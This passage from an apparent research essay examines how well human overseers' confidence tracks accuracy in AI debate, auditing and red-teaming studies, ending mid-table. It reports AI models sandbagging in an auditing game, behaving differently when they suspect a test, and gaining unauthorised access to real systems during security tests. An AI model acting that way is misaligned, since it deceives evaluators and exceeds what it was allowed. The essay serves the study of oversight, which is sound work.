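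Participants could have read too much into their research, as the researchers believe, or simply have trusted the AI too much. Suppose they believed that the AI was right about 83% of the time but applied this belief fully only in their last report. Even if they weighed their research correctly, their log-odds would rise by about 0.46 on wrong answers and 1.2 on right ones, which matches the estimates for the group without research lists. If they had applied the true figure of 75%, the late adjustment would have been less than half as large as needed to match those estimates. Either mistake would be a failure of calibration on these questions, but only the first is the confirmation bias in the paper's title.

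This experiment provides little evidence about whether weaker overseers are more overconfident. Accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in the group without research lists and 6 in the group with them. If each participant had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. As with the law-school questions, relying on the same AI left few real differences in accuracy between people to study. Ten people who did the task without AI also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Recchia and colleagues report that two of those ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

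### Do debates keep judges from becoming too sure?

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants saw only the AI's preferred answer and its reasons, whereas debate shows judges both sides. Early experiments assigned the answers to be defended and compared debate with consultancy, in which judges hear from only one side. According to Recchia and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

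*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares debate with consultancy among judges who already hold strong beliefs. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, decided whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 debate sessions and the consultant in 448 consultancy sessions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy.

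The judges' final Brier score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Some of this gap comes from accuracy alone. The uncertainty part of the score is h(1 − h), where h is the judges' hit rate. It is 0.21 for debate, where judges were right 70% of the time, and 0.24 for consultancy, where they were right 60% of the time. Subtracting it leaves 0.021 for debate and 0.095 for consultancy. Each remainder equals the squared calibration error minus resolution. Resolution can't be negative, so the squared calibration error after consultancy was at least 0.095, which means a typical gap of at least 31 points between confidence and hit rate. The judges would have earned a better score, 0.25, by writing 50% every time. The remainder for debate is small enough to be sampling error.

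However, these judges gave ratings from 0 to 100, not probabilities. Some rated their initial confidence below 40, which makes no sense as a probability on a true-or-false question, because someone who thought their answer was less than 40% likely to be right would have chosen the other one. Treating such ratings as percentages makes the Brier score worse than it should be.

High ratings are easier to interpret. In both debate and consultancy, the judges were most overconfident when their ratings were above 80. If a rating of 0 meant "just guessing", a rating of 80 would mean 90% confidence, and the judges would be even more overconfident. Noise may explain some of this overconfidence, because it flattens any calibration curve. But judges from the same pool did both tasks, so noise is less likely to explain the difference between debate and consultancy.

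The paper also reports that confidence rose by 20 points with consultancy and 10 with debate among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session. These figures leave out everyone whom the session corrected, though they look similar to the finding by Recchia and colleagues. In the search example above, confidence fell to 43% among the overseers who found a contradiction, and they would have switched to the right answer. Those who stayed wrong had all become more confident, and justifiably, given what they had found. To detect a mistake in how judges weigh evidence, researchers have to include those who changed their minds.

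Another measure in the paper averages the change in confidence across judges with right and wrong answers, counting confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. If judges weigh evidence correctly, the average probability they give to the truth should not fall, whatever they believed at first. With debate, the measure rose by about 15 points among both sceptical judges and those with mainstream views. With consultancy, it rose by 7 points among sceptical judges, which could be chance, and fell by 13 among those with mainstream views. The fall is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05) and the scale isn't a true probability scale, but this is better evidence of misjudgment than the confidence of judges who stayed wrong.

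### More confidence, but not always more accuracy

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person saw one debate or consultancy session, with arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, about a scientific or technological development such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computers. Before and after the session, they chose between a true statement and a false one and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). The table compares consultancy with the simplest form of debate.

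| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51% | 41% |
| Right after | 49% | 58% |
| Average confidence rating before | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence rating after | 73 | 68 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |

Carro and colleagues suggest that the rise in confidence with consultancy may reflect overconfidence. After the sessions, these judges' confidence rating averaged 73, but they were right 49% of the time. A rating of 73 means 73% if the scale ran from impossible to certain, and 87% if it started at a 50% guess, so the judges were overconfident by 25 or 38 points on average.

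The choice of statements and judges helped produce this result. The researchers wrote each false statement to be a plausible rival to the true one and to fit a common misconception, such as the belief that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft. They also aimed for a sample in which about half the judges held the misconception, and sometimes removed people at random to get closer to that balance. Judges in such a study will be right about half the time before the session. As with other selected sets of questions, the size of their overconfidence is therefore weak evidence of how they would judge typical AI outputs.

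The change in confidence is more informative, but the consultancy group is small. Its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +12. If the lowest rating means a 50% guess, the 16-point rise in ratings is a rise of only 8 percentage points in stated probability. The interval includes an 8-point gain in accuracy, so the consultancy results alone don't prove that the extra confidence was unjustified.

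The comparison with debate is stronger. Accuracy rose by 19 points more with debate than with consultancy (95% confidence interval about 2 to 36), while confidence rose by 6 points less. But the debate group began with unusually low accuracy, so regression to the mean could explain part of its gain. Two other groups also read debates, then discussed them with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% before the debate to 59% after it, a clear gain but smaller than the 16 points in the table.

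After the debate, the researchers also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same topic. Average confidence rose by only 4 points, which could be chance. Accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% on the original statements, but because the statements were different, this doesn't show that accuracy improved.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Judges' confidence after a debate helped identify which judgments were right. Carro and colleagues combined the judges from the simple debate experiment with those who later discussed the debate with other people. They then calculated selective accuracy, which is the accuracy of only those judgments that meet a minimum confidence rating.

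| Judgments kept | Proportion right |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| Confidence of 75 or more | 74.0% |
| Confidence of 85 or more | 75.0% |

Only 27.6% of judgments, about 60, had a confidence rating of 85 or more. Of these, 45 (75%) were right, compared with 56% of the rest. This 19-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but the top group is so small that its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 brought almost no improvement.

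Selective accuracy measures how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones, so it can rise even when judges are badly calibrated. Here, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were wrong a quarter of the time. They were overconfident by at least 10 points if the ratings are percentages, or at least 17 if the scale runs from a 50% guess to certainty. A firm could still use the ratings to decide which judgments to check, as long as it didn't treat 85 as an 85% chance of being right.

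Each person judged only one debate, so the result mixes differences between people with differences between topics. The confident judges may have known more or seen an easier debate. The data can't show whether an individual overseer would be more confident when right than when wrong. A firm needs to know this to choose which of Ada's verdicts to recheck.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether confidence is useful for combining votes. They put judges who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority vote was right in 45 groups, and a vote weighted by confidence was right in 47. The weighted vote did best of all their methods for human judges, but a difference of two groups is too small to show that the weights helped.

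### Do unsure judges learn more?

The same researchers report that judges who were less confident before a debate gained about 4 to 5 percentage points more accuracy from it than more confident judges did, depending on the cutoff between the groups. None of these differences was statistically significant. With this sample size, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true difference could be large or could favour the confident judges. A study would need roughly 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points.

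A significant result would still be hard to interpret. If confidence tracks accuracy at all, unsure judges start with more wrong answers and so have more to correct. Suppose 60% of unsure judges and 40% of confident judges are wrong at first, and a debate corrects a quarter of the wrong answers in each group without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 15 points among the unsure judges and 10 among the confident ones, although both groups are equally good at learning from debates.

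Comparing only judges who began with a wrong answer avoids this problem. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate corrected 62% of those with initial confidence below 40, compared with 50% of those in the middle range and 33% of those above 70. The lowest-confidence group had only about 13 sessions, so the 62% figure is very uncertain. People who weigh evidence well would also show this trend, since it takes less evidence to overturn a weak belief than a strong one. The trend therefore doesn't show that the confident judges were stubborn or that the unsure ones knew more about their own errors.

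### Over-reliance without overconfidence

Some studies measure whether people follow an AI's mistakes but not how sure those people are. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Without help, people were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI checker that searched the web and judged each claim was right 87.7% of the time.

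The researchers used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and asked people about the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, a majority vote of the human checkers was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence as well led them to rely on the AI too much.

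The confidence in this experiment was the AI checker's, calculated from how often it gave the same verdict when asked repeatedly. Someone who copies the AI's verdict on every sentence and reports 88% confidence relies on it completely but is almost perfectly calibrated across the full set. On the 280 difficult sentences, where the AI is right only 60.5% of the time, the same 88% confidence would be about 27 points too high. Measuring only whether people agree with the AI can't show whether they are well calibrated or overconfident.

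The scoring also hid some justified doubt. People could answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but Jain and colleagues counted that answer as wrong. This makes sense if the aim is to maximise correct labels, but in a study of oversight it would not distinguish an overseer who recognises that a case is too difficult from one who confidently accepts an error.

Xu and colleagues did ask people for their confidence when they tested AI assistance on a wider range of tasks. On 191 questions where the AI was unsure, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's own 37.7%. People benefited mainly by adopting good suggestions rather than by catching bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points when they were wrong, which was not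 statistically significant.

The recalibration described earlier is sensible for combining human and AI answers, but it removes any general overconfidence from people's ratings. Testing whether assistance makes people overconfident would require comparing their original confidence ratings with and without assistance.

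## What can red-teaming and auditing exercises show about confidence?

The oversight experiments in the last section collected many verdicts on questions whose answers the researchers knew. Red-teaming and auditing exercises usually produce one report from one team about a handful of AI systems. An opponent may have chosen those systems to mislead the team, and outside staged exercises the truth may be unknown. These exercises are closer to real safety decisions than quiz questions are, but they offer far fewer chances to compare confidence with accuracy.

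### One team and five models

In an auditing game, one team prepares AI models, some of which have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to work out which ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, held in 2025. The flaw was sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in tests and could make a dangerous model look harmless.

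The red team supplied five models: two sandbagging models, which underperformed on at least one set of test tasks, and three benign ones. The blue team didn't know which were which. It spent 160 person-hours examining them and then estimated the probability that each was sandbagging. In a second phase, it got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and it revised its estimates without learning how accurate the first ones were. To win, it had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one, and support its accusations with evidence that the referee found clear enough.

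| Model | Truth | Credence, phase one | Credence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Classified correctly | | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 95% interval for the hit rate | | 1–72% | 5–85% |
| Brier score | | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The team would have had a better Brier score, 0.25, if it had assigned 50% to every model. In phase one, the team even reported that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". If we count any credence above 50% as a verdict of sandbagging, the team's average confidence in its phase-one verdicts was 89%, well above the interval for its hit rate. In phase two it was 77%, inside the interval.

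Taylor and colleagues describe both results as worse than chance, but they are only weak evidence that the team's methods tended to give wrong answers. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. The results are stronger evidence that the methods didn't justify credences above 90%.

Even that evidence is weaker than five independent mistakes would be, because the mistakes may share a cause. In phase one, the team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the benign models often looked suspicious. If most of the team's verdicts rested on the belief that odd-looking results were a sign of sandbagging, and the team was justifiably 90% sure of that belief, there would still be a one in ten chance that most of the verdicts would fail together.

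The team also gave a credence for each model on each set of tasks, 21 in all, but these aren't independent. The five credences for Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, all lay between 15% and 25% in phase one and between 65% and 92% in phase two, so they rose together when the team changed its mind about the model. The separate credences do show that the one correct classification in phase one was partly luck. The team's highest credence for Oak, 92%, was on a set of reasoning problems where Oak wasn't sandbagging. Its credence was 75% on the computer-security puzzles, where Oak was sandbagging.

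### Credences written to win

Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its credences to improve its chances of winning. Under the rules, any credence between 50% and 90% guaranteed a loss, because it was too low for a sandbagging model and too high for a benign one. A team that was 70% sure a model was sandbagging therefore had to report at least 90% to win if it was right.

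The credences fit this explanation. Four of the five in phase one lie between 91% and 95%. In phase two, the team gave Maple and Oak 49% each, just below the limit for benign models, although it gave each a 60% chance of sandbagging on one set of tasks. A model that sandbags on one set is a sandbagging model, so the overall credence should have been at least 60%. The referee's count of two correct classifications also depends on these two figures, since classifying the models as benign was right for Maple and wrong for Oak.

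The team's Brier score would have been poor even if the team hadn't exaggerated its confidence. If it had really been 70% sure wherever it wrote more than 90% in phase one, the score would still have been 0.42. But its average confidence would have been 71%, just inside the interval for its hit rate, so the amount of overconfidence depends on how far the rules inflated its answers.

These credences also come from a team, so AISI can't use them to measure how well calibrated any individual auditor was. The team's members may have disagreed, and the submitted figures don't show whether one persuasive colleague or a shared impression produced them.

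### Cases that an opponent chose

The red team picked both the models and the test tasks to defeat the blue team, so the hit rate describes how well this blue team did against this red team. In an earlier trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, though the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models. A company's real models might be easier or harder to judge than either set. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* suggests that genuinely deceptive models might be easier to catch, because they would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform.

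In the earlier example, overseers trusted any legal answer that cited the right clause, and a misleading set of answers made this sensible rule look bad. The blue team has less of an excuse, because it knew that an opponent was trying to fool it. It had good reason to keep its credences closer to 50%, though the rules for winning gave it an incentive to move them further away.

The classification of models as sandbagging or benign was also debatable. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as sandbagging if it could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some set of tasks once they unlocked its full ability. When the blue team trained the benign models, some of them also improved, perhaps because they had never performed at their best. In a commentary, Taylor and Bloom, who helped run the game, write that the sandbagging models probably weren't different enough from benign models that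 underperform for innocent reasons. Some of the team's false alarms may therefore have been responses to real underperformance that counted as benign under the rules.

The paper doesn't claim a detection rate because ten models, counting the five from the trial game, are too few to cover the strategies a red team might use, and there was only one blue team. That team couldn't repeat the exercise because it would already know the answers. Taylor and Bloom value the game for showing how detection methods fail.

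### Why more teams don't mean more cases

In an earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), several teams audited one model. Taylor and Bloom point out that the game included no benign models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The teams had to identify the model's hidden objective, whereas the AISI team had to decide whether a model had a particular flaw.

Several teams can show how much a result depends on who does the audit. They say much less about how often auditors would succeed on other models. Suppose half of all flawed models are easy, so that any team has a 90% chance of catching the flaw, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The overall hit rate is 50%. If k teams each audit the same m randomly chosen models, the variance of the observed hit rate is

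v_M/m + v_T/(mk)

Here v_M is the variance between models in how easy they are to catch, 0.16 in this example, and v_T is the remaining variance between verdicts on the same model, 0.09. With ten teams and one model, the standard deviation is 41 percentage points, because usually either nearly all the teams succeed or nearly all fail. With one team and ten models, it is 16 points. Ten verdicts on one model give about as much information as one and a half independent verdicts.

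Extra teams add even less to a calibration study if they rely on the same evidence. If ten teams reach the same conclusion and are each justifiably 80% sure of it, they will all be right or all be wrong.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead increased the number of cases. For *AuditBench*, they built 56 models with hidden behaviours and used AI agents as the auditors. With each set of tools, each agent had 16 attempts at every model, for a total of 896. With basic chat tools, the agents identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. But they succeeded in 60 of 64 attempts on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, and in only 17 of 64 on models that deferred too much to users.

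The 56 models share 14 behaviours, so the precision of the 35.5% depends on how similar the results are across attempts at the same behaviour. The margin of error would be about 3 points if all 896 attempts were independent, and about 25 points if attempts at the same behaviour always had the same result. The benchmark also can't measure calibration in the sense used here, because every model has a hidden behaviour and an agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, however unsure it is.

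### What finding nothing shows

Many red-team exercises end without a failure. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, for small medical trials, for the upper 95% confidence limit on an event's rate when no events are observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the 3/n version, known as the rule of three, for samples larger than 30. If five tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%. The limit falls to about 10% after 30 tests without a failure and 1% after 300.

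The 3/n limit is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the results, not the most likely rate. Drug regulators also use 3/n to classify how common a side effect is when doctors report it only after the drug has gone on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make side effects look more common than they are.

The calculation also assumes that the red team would notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. If an overseer recognises only a share s of failures, the limit rises to about 3/(ns). With 300 clean trials and an overseer who misses half the failures, the limit is 2%.

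The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one harmful request may all fail for the same reason, and would then count as little more than one trial. The limit applies only to the kinds of trial the red team sampled. If every prompt was in English, 300 refusals set no limit on how often the model would comply with requests in Welsh.

A test can miss failures even when it samples the right conditions. Suppose a model fails on one request in 10,000. It has a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 requests without failing, yet it will fail about 100 times in a million requests. An overseer may be right to be 99% sure that the next answer is safe, but shouldn't be 99% sure that the model will never fail in use.

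In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a test that found no failures by estimating how likely each request was to produce one, even if it didn't when tried. They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful but imprecise, and it works only if people's later requests resemble those in the test.

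In phase two of the AISI game, the blue team's credence that Oak was sandbagging on the security puzzles fell from 75% to 45%, although the team hadn't had time to train any model on them. Later analysis showed that this training would have revealed a large improvement.

### Scoring a clean verdict later

When a team reports that it "found no serious problems", it describes only its own search, so later discoveries can't show that the report was right or wrong. The team could also state the probability that anyone will find a failure of a given severity within the next year. Researchers could then compare many such forecasts with what people found.

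In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company later found relevant transcripts that it had left out of the scan, and one of them contained a fourth incident. The rule of three could not have accounted for the fourth incident, because it was outside the set that Anthropic had searched.

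Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. Finding all four is some evidence that the new search was sensitive, but it is also compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. This evidence is even weaker if knowing about those incidents helped Anthropic decide what to search for.

Scores based on later discoveries usually make overseers look better than they are. Suppose teams declare 100 models free of serious flaws, each with 95% confidence, but 15 of the models have one. If people discover only five of these flaws within the year, 95 of the verdicts will seem right and the teams will look perfectly calibrated, even though only 85 were right. Correcting the score requires an estimate of the share of flaws that the later search would find, which probably differs between a model that millions of people use and one that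 hardly anyone does.

### Models that suspect a test

A test that finds no problems is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the findings, reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

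In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test. If it considered this in 96% of 300 runs with no failures, only the other 12 runs would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be 22% instead of 1%.

But a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts. Leaving out 43% of the 300 runs would raise the limit only to about 1.7%. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

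Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. An overseer therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested just by assuming that every model behaves better in tests.

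When a model often suspects that it is being tested, it may be reasonable for evaluators to claim less. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing company Apollo Research decided that it could learn little about the alignment of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, however, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that a model that attacked real people's systems during a test often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

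## Which study design would validly show miscalibrated oversight?

Red-team exercises produce too few verdicts to show how well overseers' confidence tracks their accuracy. Larger studies can show this, but "miscalibrated oversight" covers three claims that need different evidence. Overseers may be overconfident on average, their confidence may fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, or weaker overseers may be worse calibrated because they are weaker. Cleo, for example, wasn't overconfident, but she reported 70% confidence in every verdict, so her confidence couldn't help identify her errors.

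| Claim | What could produce it falsely | Remedy | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers are overconfident on average | Trick questions, an unrealistic share of AI errors, ratings treated as probabilities, errors in the answer key | Random outputs from real use, weights that restore the true base rate, stated probabilities, double-checked labels | The whole confidence interval for overconfidence lies below a limit set in advance, such as 5 points |
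| Confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones | Too few wrong verdicts, ratings pooled across people, outputs that are all equally hard | Extra AI errors, an AUC for each person, the normal range of difficulty | The AUC is clearly above the level the firm needs, such as 0.6 |
| Weaker overseers are worse calibrated because they are weaker | Luck in scores, the limits of the scale, small-sample bias, differences in effort | Skill measured on separate outputs, random assignment to training that raises skill | The corrected slope of overconfidence on skill is close to zero, or training raises skill without improving calibration |

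A result must be precise to refute a claim. A small study that finds no significant overconfidence may still be compatible with overconfidence of 15 points, so researchers should decide beforehand how much overconfidence would matter.

The claim about weaker overseers also implies that low skill causes poor calibration. But overseers with low hit rates may be tired or badly paid, which could also harm their calibration. Measuring skill better can't rule that out, so researchers have to change some people's skill and see whether their calibration changes.

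### Real outputs with extra errors

Suppose a firm wants to test its reviewers on its language model's answers to contract questions, and about 5% of the answers are wrong. It should draw the answers at random from real use, because a hand-picked set can make the same reviewers look underconfident or overconfident. But a random batch of 200 would contain only about ten wrong answers. So the firm has specialists check 2,000 random answers, and they find 100 wrong ones. The study uses all 100, plus 100 drawn at random from the 1,900 correct answers.

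Each correct answer in the study now stands for 19 in real use, so the analysis has to count it 19 times. The table applies this weighting to most of one reviewer's verdicts.

| Verdict | On correct answers | On wrong answers | Right in the study | Right after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted with 90% confidence | 80 | 40 | 80 of 120 (67%) | 1,520 of 1,560 (97%) |
| Rejected with 80% confidence | 10 | 40 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 230 (17%) |

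Without the weights, the reviewer looks 23 points overconfident about acceptances and perfectly calibrated about rejections. With them, the reviewer is 7 points underconfident about acceptances and 63 points overconfident about rejections.

The weights are valid only if the reviewer would judge each answer the same way when wrong answers are rare. If the verdicts themselves would change, no weighting can correct for it. When the thing people are looking for is rare, they often miss more of it and raise fewer false alarms, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with 290 users of a medical labelling platform who looked for cancerous blood cells. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed such cells. The platform mixed in other images with known answers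 and gave feedback only on those. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

Extra errors may also keep people more alert than they are at work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent on six programming tasks. On two tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, which the automatic checks missed, and on two others it visibly failed the checks. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small but a good reason to randomise the order of outputs.

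Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses it in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The FDA allows extra diseased cases, since a trial in ordinary practice might need too many patients, but warns that the extra cases will probably change how readers perform. Ada's firm can check for such a change by giving a random group of reviewers an ordinary sample, with 5% wrong answers, mixed into their normal work. If these reviewers catch about the same share of wrong answers as the others, and wrongly reject about the same share of correct ones, the weights are reasonable.

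Studies differ on whether to tell people how common the target is. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* told readers that about half the cases were malignant, whereas *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists keeping readers unaware of the prevalence as a feature of good design. In a calibration study, this choice determines the right analysis. A reviewer who knows that half the answers are wrong should state probabilities that fit the study, so researchers should compare them with the unweighted hit rates. A reviewer who assumes the usual 5% error rate will already state probabilities that fit real use, so researchers should compare those with the weighted hit rates. An answer that deserves 50% in the study deserves 95% in real use, because the odds that any given answer is correct are 19 times higher there.

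### Asking for a probability and paying for it

The reviewer marks each answer correct or wrong, states the probability that this verdict is right, and then decides whether to escalate. The FDA similarly recommends basing error rates on readers' explicit decisions, because a rating doesn't show what the reader would have done. It also advises training readers on the rating scale with cases that aren't in the test.

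A proper scoring rule gives people the highest expected reward when they report their true confidence. One popular version uses q, the reviewer's stated probability that their verdict is right, to set their chance of winning a prize. The chance is 1 − (1 − q)² if the verdict is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. A reviewer who is 80% sure and says so wins 96% of the time when right and 36% when wrong, or 84% overall. Saying 70% instead lowers the overall chance only to 83%.

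Exaggerating doubt barely lowers a reviewer's chance of the bonus, so explaining the payoffs in full can backfire. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the true probability of an event and then asked them to report it. Students who saw the numerical payoffs often moved their reports towards 50%, while those who didn't made fewer false reports and showed no systematic bias. When the researchers repeated an earlier experiment on competition, they found that men were more overconfident than women only if participants hadn't seen the payoffs. An oversight study that explains its payoffs in detail could also hide overconfidence. The firm should tell reviewers that honest reports give them the best chance of the bonus, but leave out the table of payoffs.

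### Separate skill scores, repeats and a trial run

The firm measures each reviewer's skill on half of the answers and their calibration on the other half, then swaps the halves and applies the correction for luck described earlier. Reviewers should review the two halves on different days, so that one bad day doesn't lower both scores.

Researchers show a few answers again later to estimate the noise in people's confidence. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same case. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the blood-cell experiment, 40 of the 180 final judgments were repeats, but they came in the same session, when people may still have remembered their first judgments.

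For average overconfidence, the analysis can be simple. Let fᵢⱼ be the probability that reviewer i states for their verdict on answer j, and let cᵢⱼ be 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

fᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ = μ + pᵢ + oⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average overconfidence, pᵢ is how far reviewer i differs from it, oⱼ is how far answer j does, and eᵢⱼ is what remains. Researchers fit this separately to correct and wrong AI answers and combine the two values of μ in the ratio 95 to 5. Treating both pᵢ and oⱼ as random means that the confidence interval allows for a new set of reviewers and a new set of answers. If researchers treat the answers as fixed, their result applies only to those answers.

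Before collecting data, the researchers publish their planned analysis, the rules for excluding people and the size of effect that would matter. They also run the analysis on simulated reviewers who have no deficit. With 100 reviewers like those in the earlier example, who each judged 20 outputs and stated their true hit rates exactly, the false slope of −0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. Regressing overconfidence on the same accuracy score would therefore show a deficit almost every time. A sound analysis should do so in only about 5% of simulations.

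### How many judgments?

If about 75% of verdicts are right, estimating that rate to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes

n = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 72

independent judgments. But judgments by the same person tend to be alike. If each person gives m judgments and any two of them correlate at ρ, the number has to rise by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 209 judgments, or 11 people.

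That is enough to estimate one hit rate, but a calibration curve with five confidence levels needs about that many judgments at each level. If overseers are 10 points overconfident, a study with a 10-point margin of error will miss it about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 147 independent judgments, or 426 judgments if each person gives 20.

Judgments of the same output are alike too, because some outputs mislead nearly everyone. With P people, K outputs and N judgments in total, the variance of the observed hit rate h is roughly

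h(1 − h) × [ρ_P/P + ρ_K/K + (1 − ρ_P − ρ_K)/N]

where ρ_P is the correlation between judgments by one person and ρ_K the correlation between judgments of one output. The table takes ρ_P as 0.1 and ρ_K as 0.2, with 11 people giving 20 judgments each.

| People who judge each output | Different outputs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | ±9.7 points |
| 2 | 110 | ±10.1 |
| 11 | 20 | ±12.7 |

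Showing each output to two people hardly reduces precision and lets researchers distinguish hard outputs from weak reviewers. Showing everyone the same 20 outputs reduces precision more, and recruiting more people hardly helps: even with 1,000 people, the margin of error would be 8.5 points. But if specialists' labels are the main expense, it makes sense to have everyone judge every labelled output, which the FDA describes as the most powerful design for a given number of cases.

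In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the log-odds people gave to the correct answer varied much more between questions (standard deviation 0.85) than between people (0.29). With 48 questions and about 100 people, questions contributed about 0.12 to the standard error of the average and people about 0.03. More questions would have made the results much more precise, but more people would have made little difference.

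A study can also have too few people. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many readers and cases a study would need to detect a 0.05 difference in AUC between two kinds of heart scan. Six radiologists would each have to read 170 cases, and five would each have to read 213. With three radiologists, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough. They recommend at least four readers if the results are to apply to other readers.

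### The price of rare errors

Estimating the share of wrong AI answers that overseers catch is more expensive, because only wrong answers count. If overseers catch about 75% of them, each of the 72 independent judgments has to be about a different wrong answer. The table shows how many randomly chosen answers specialists would have to check to find 72 wrong ones, and what that would cost at the £180 per review used in the first section.

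| AI error rate | Answers to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
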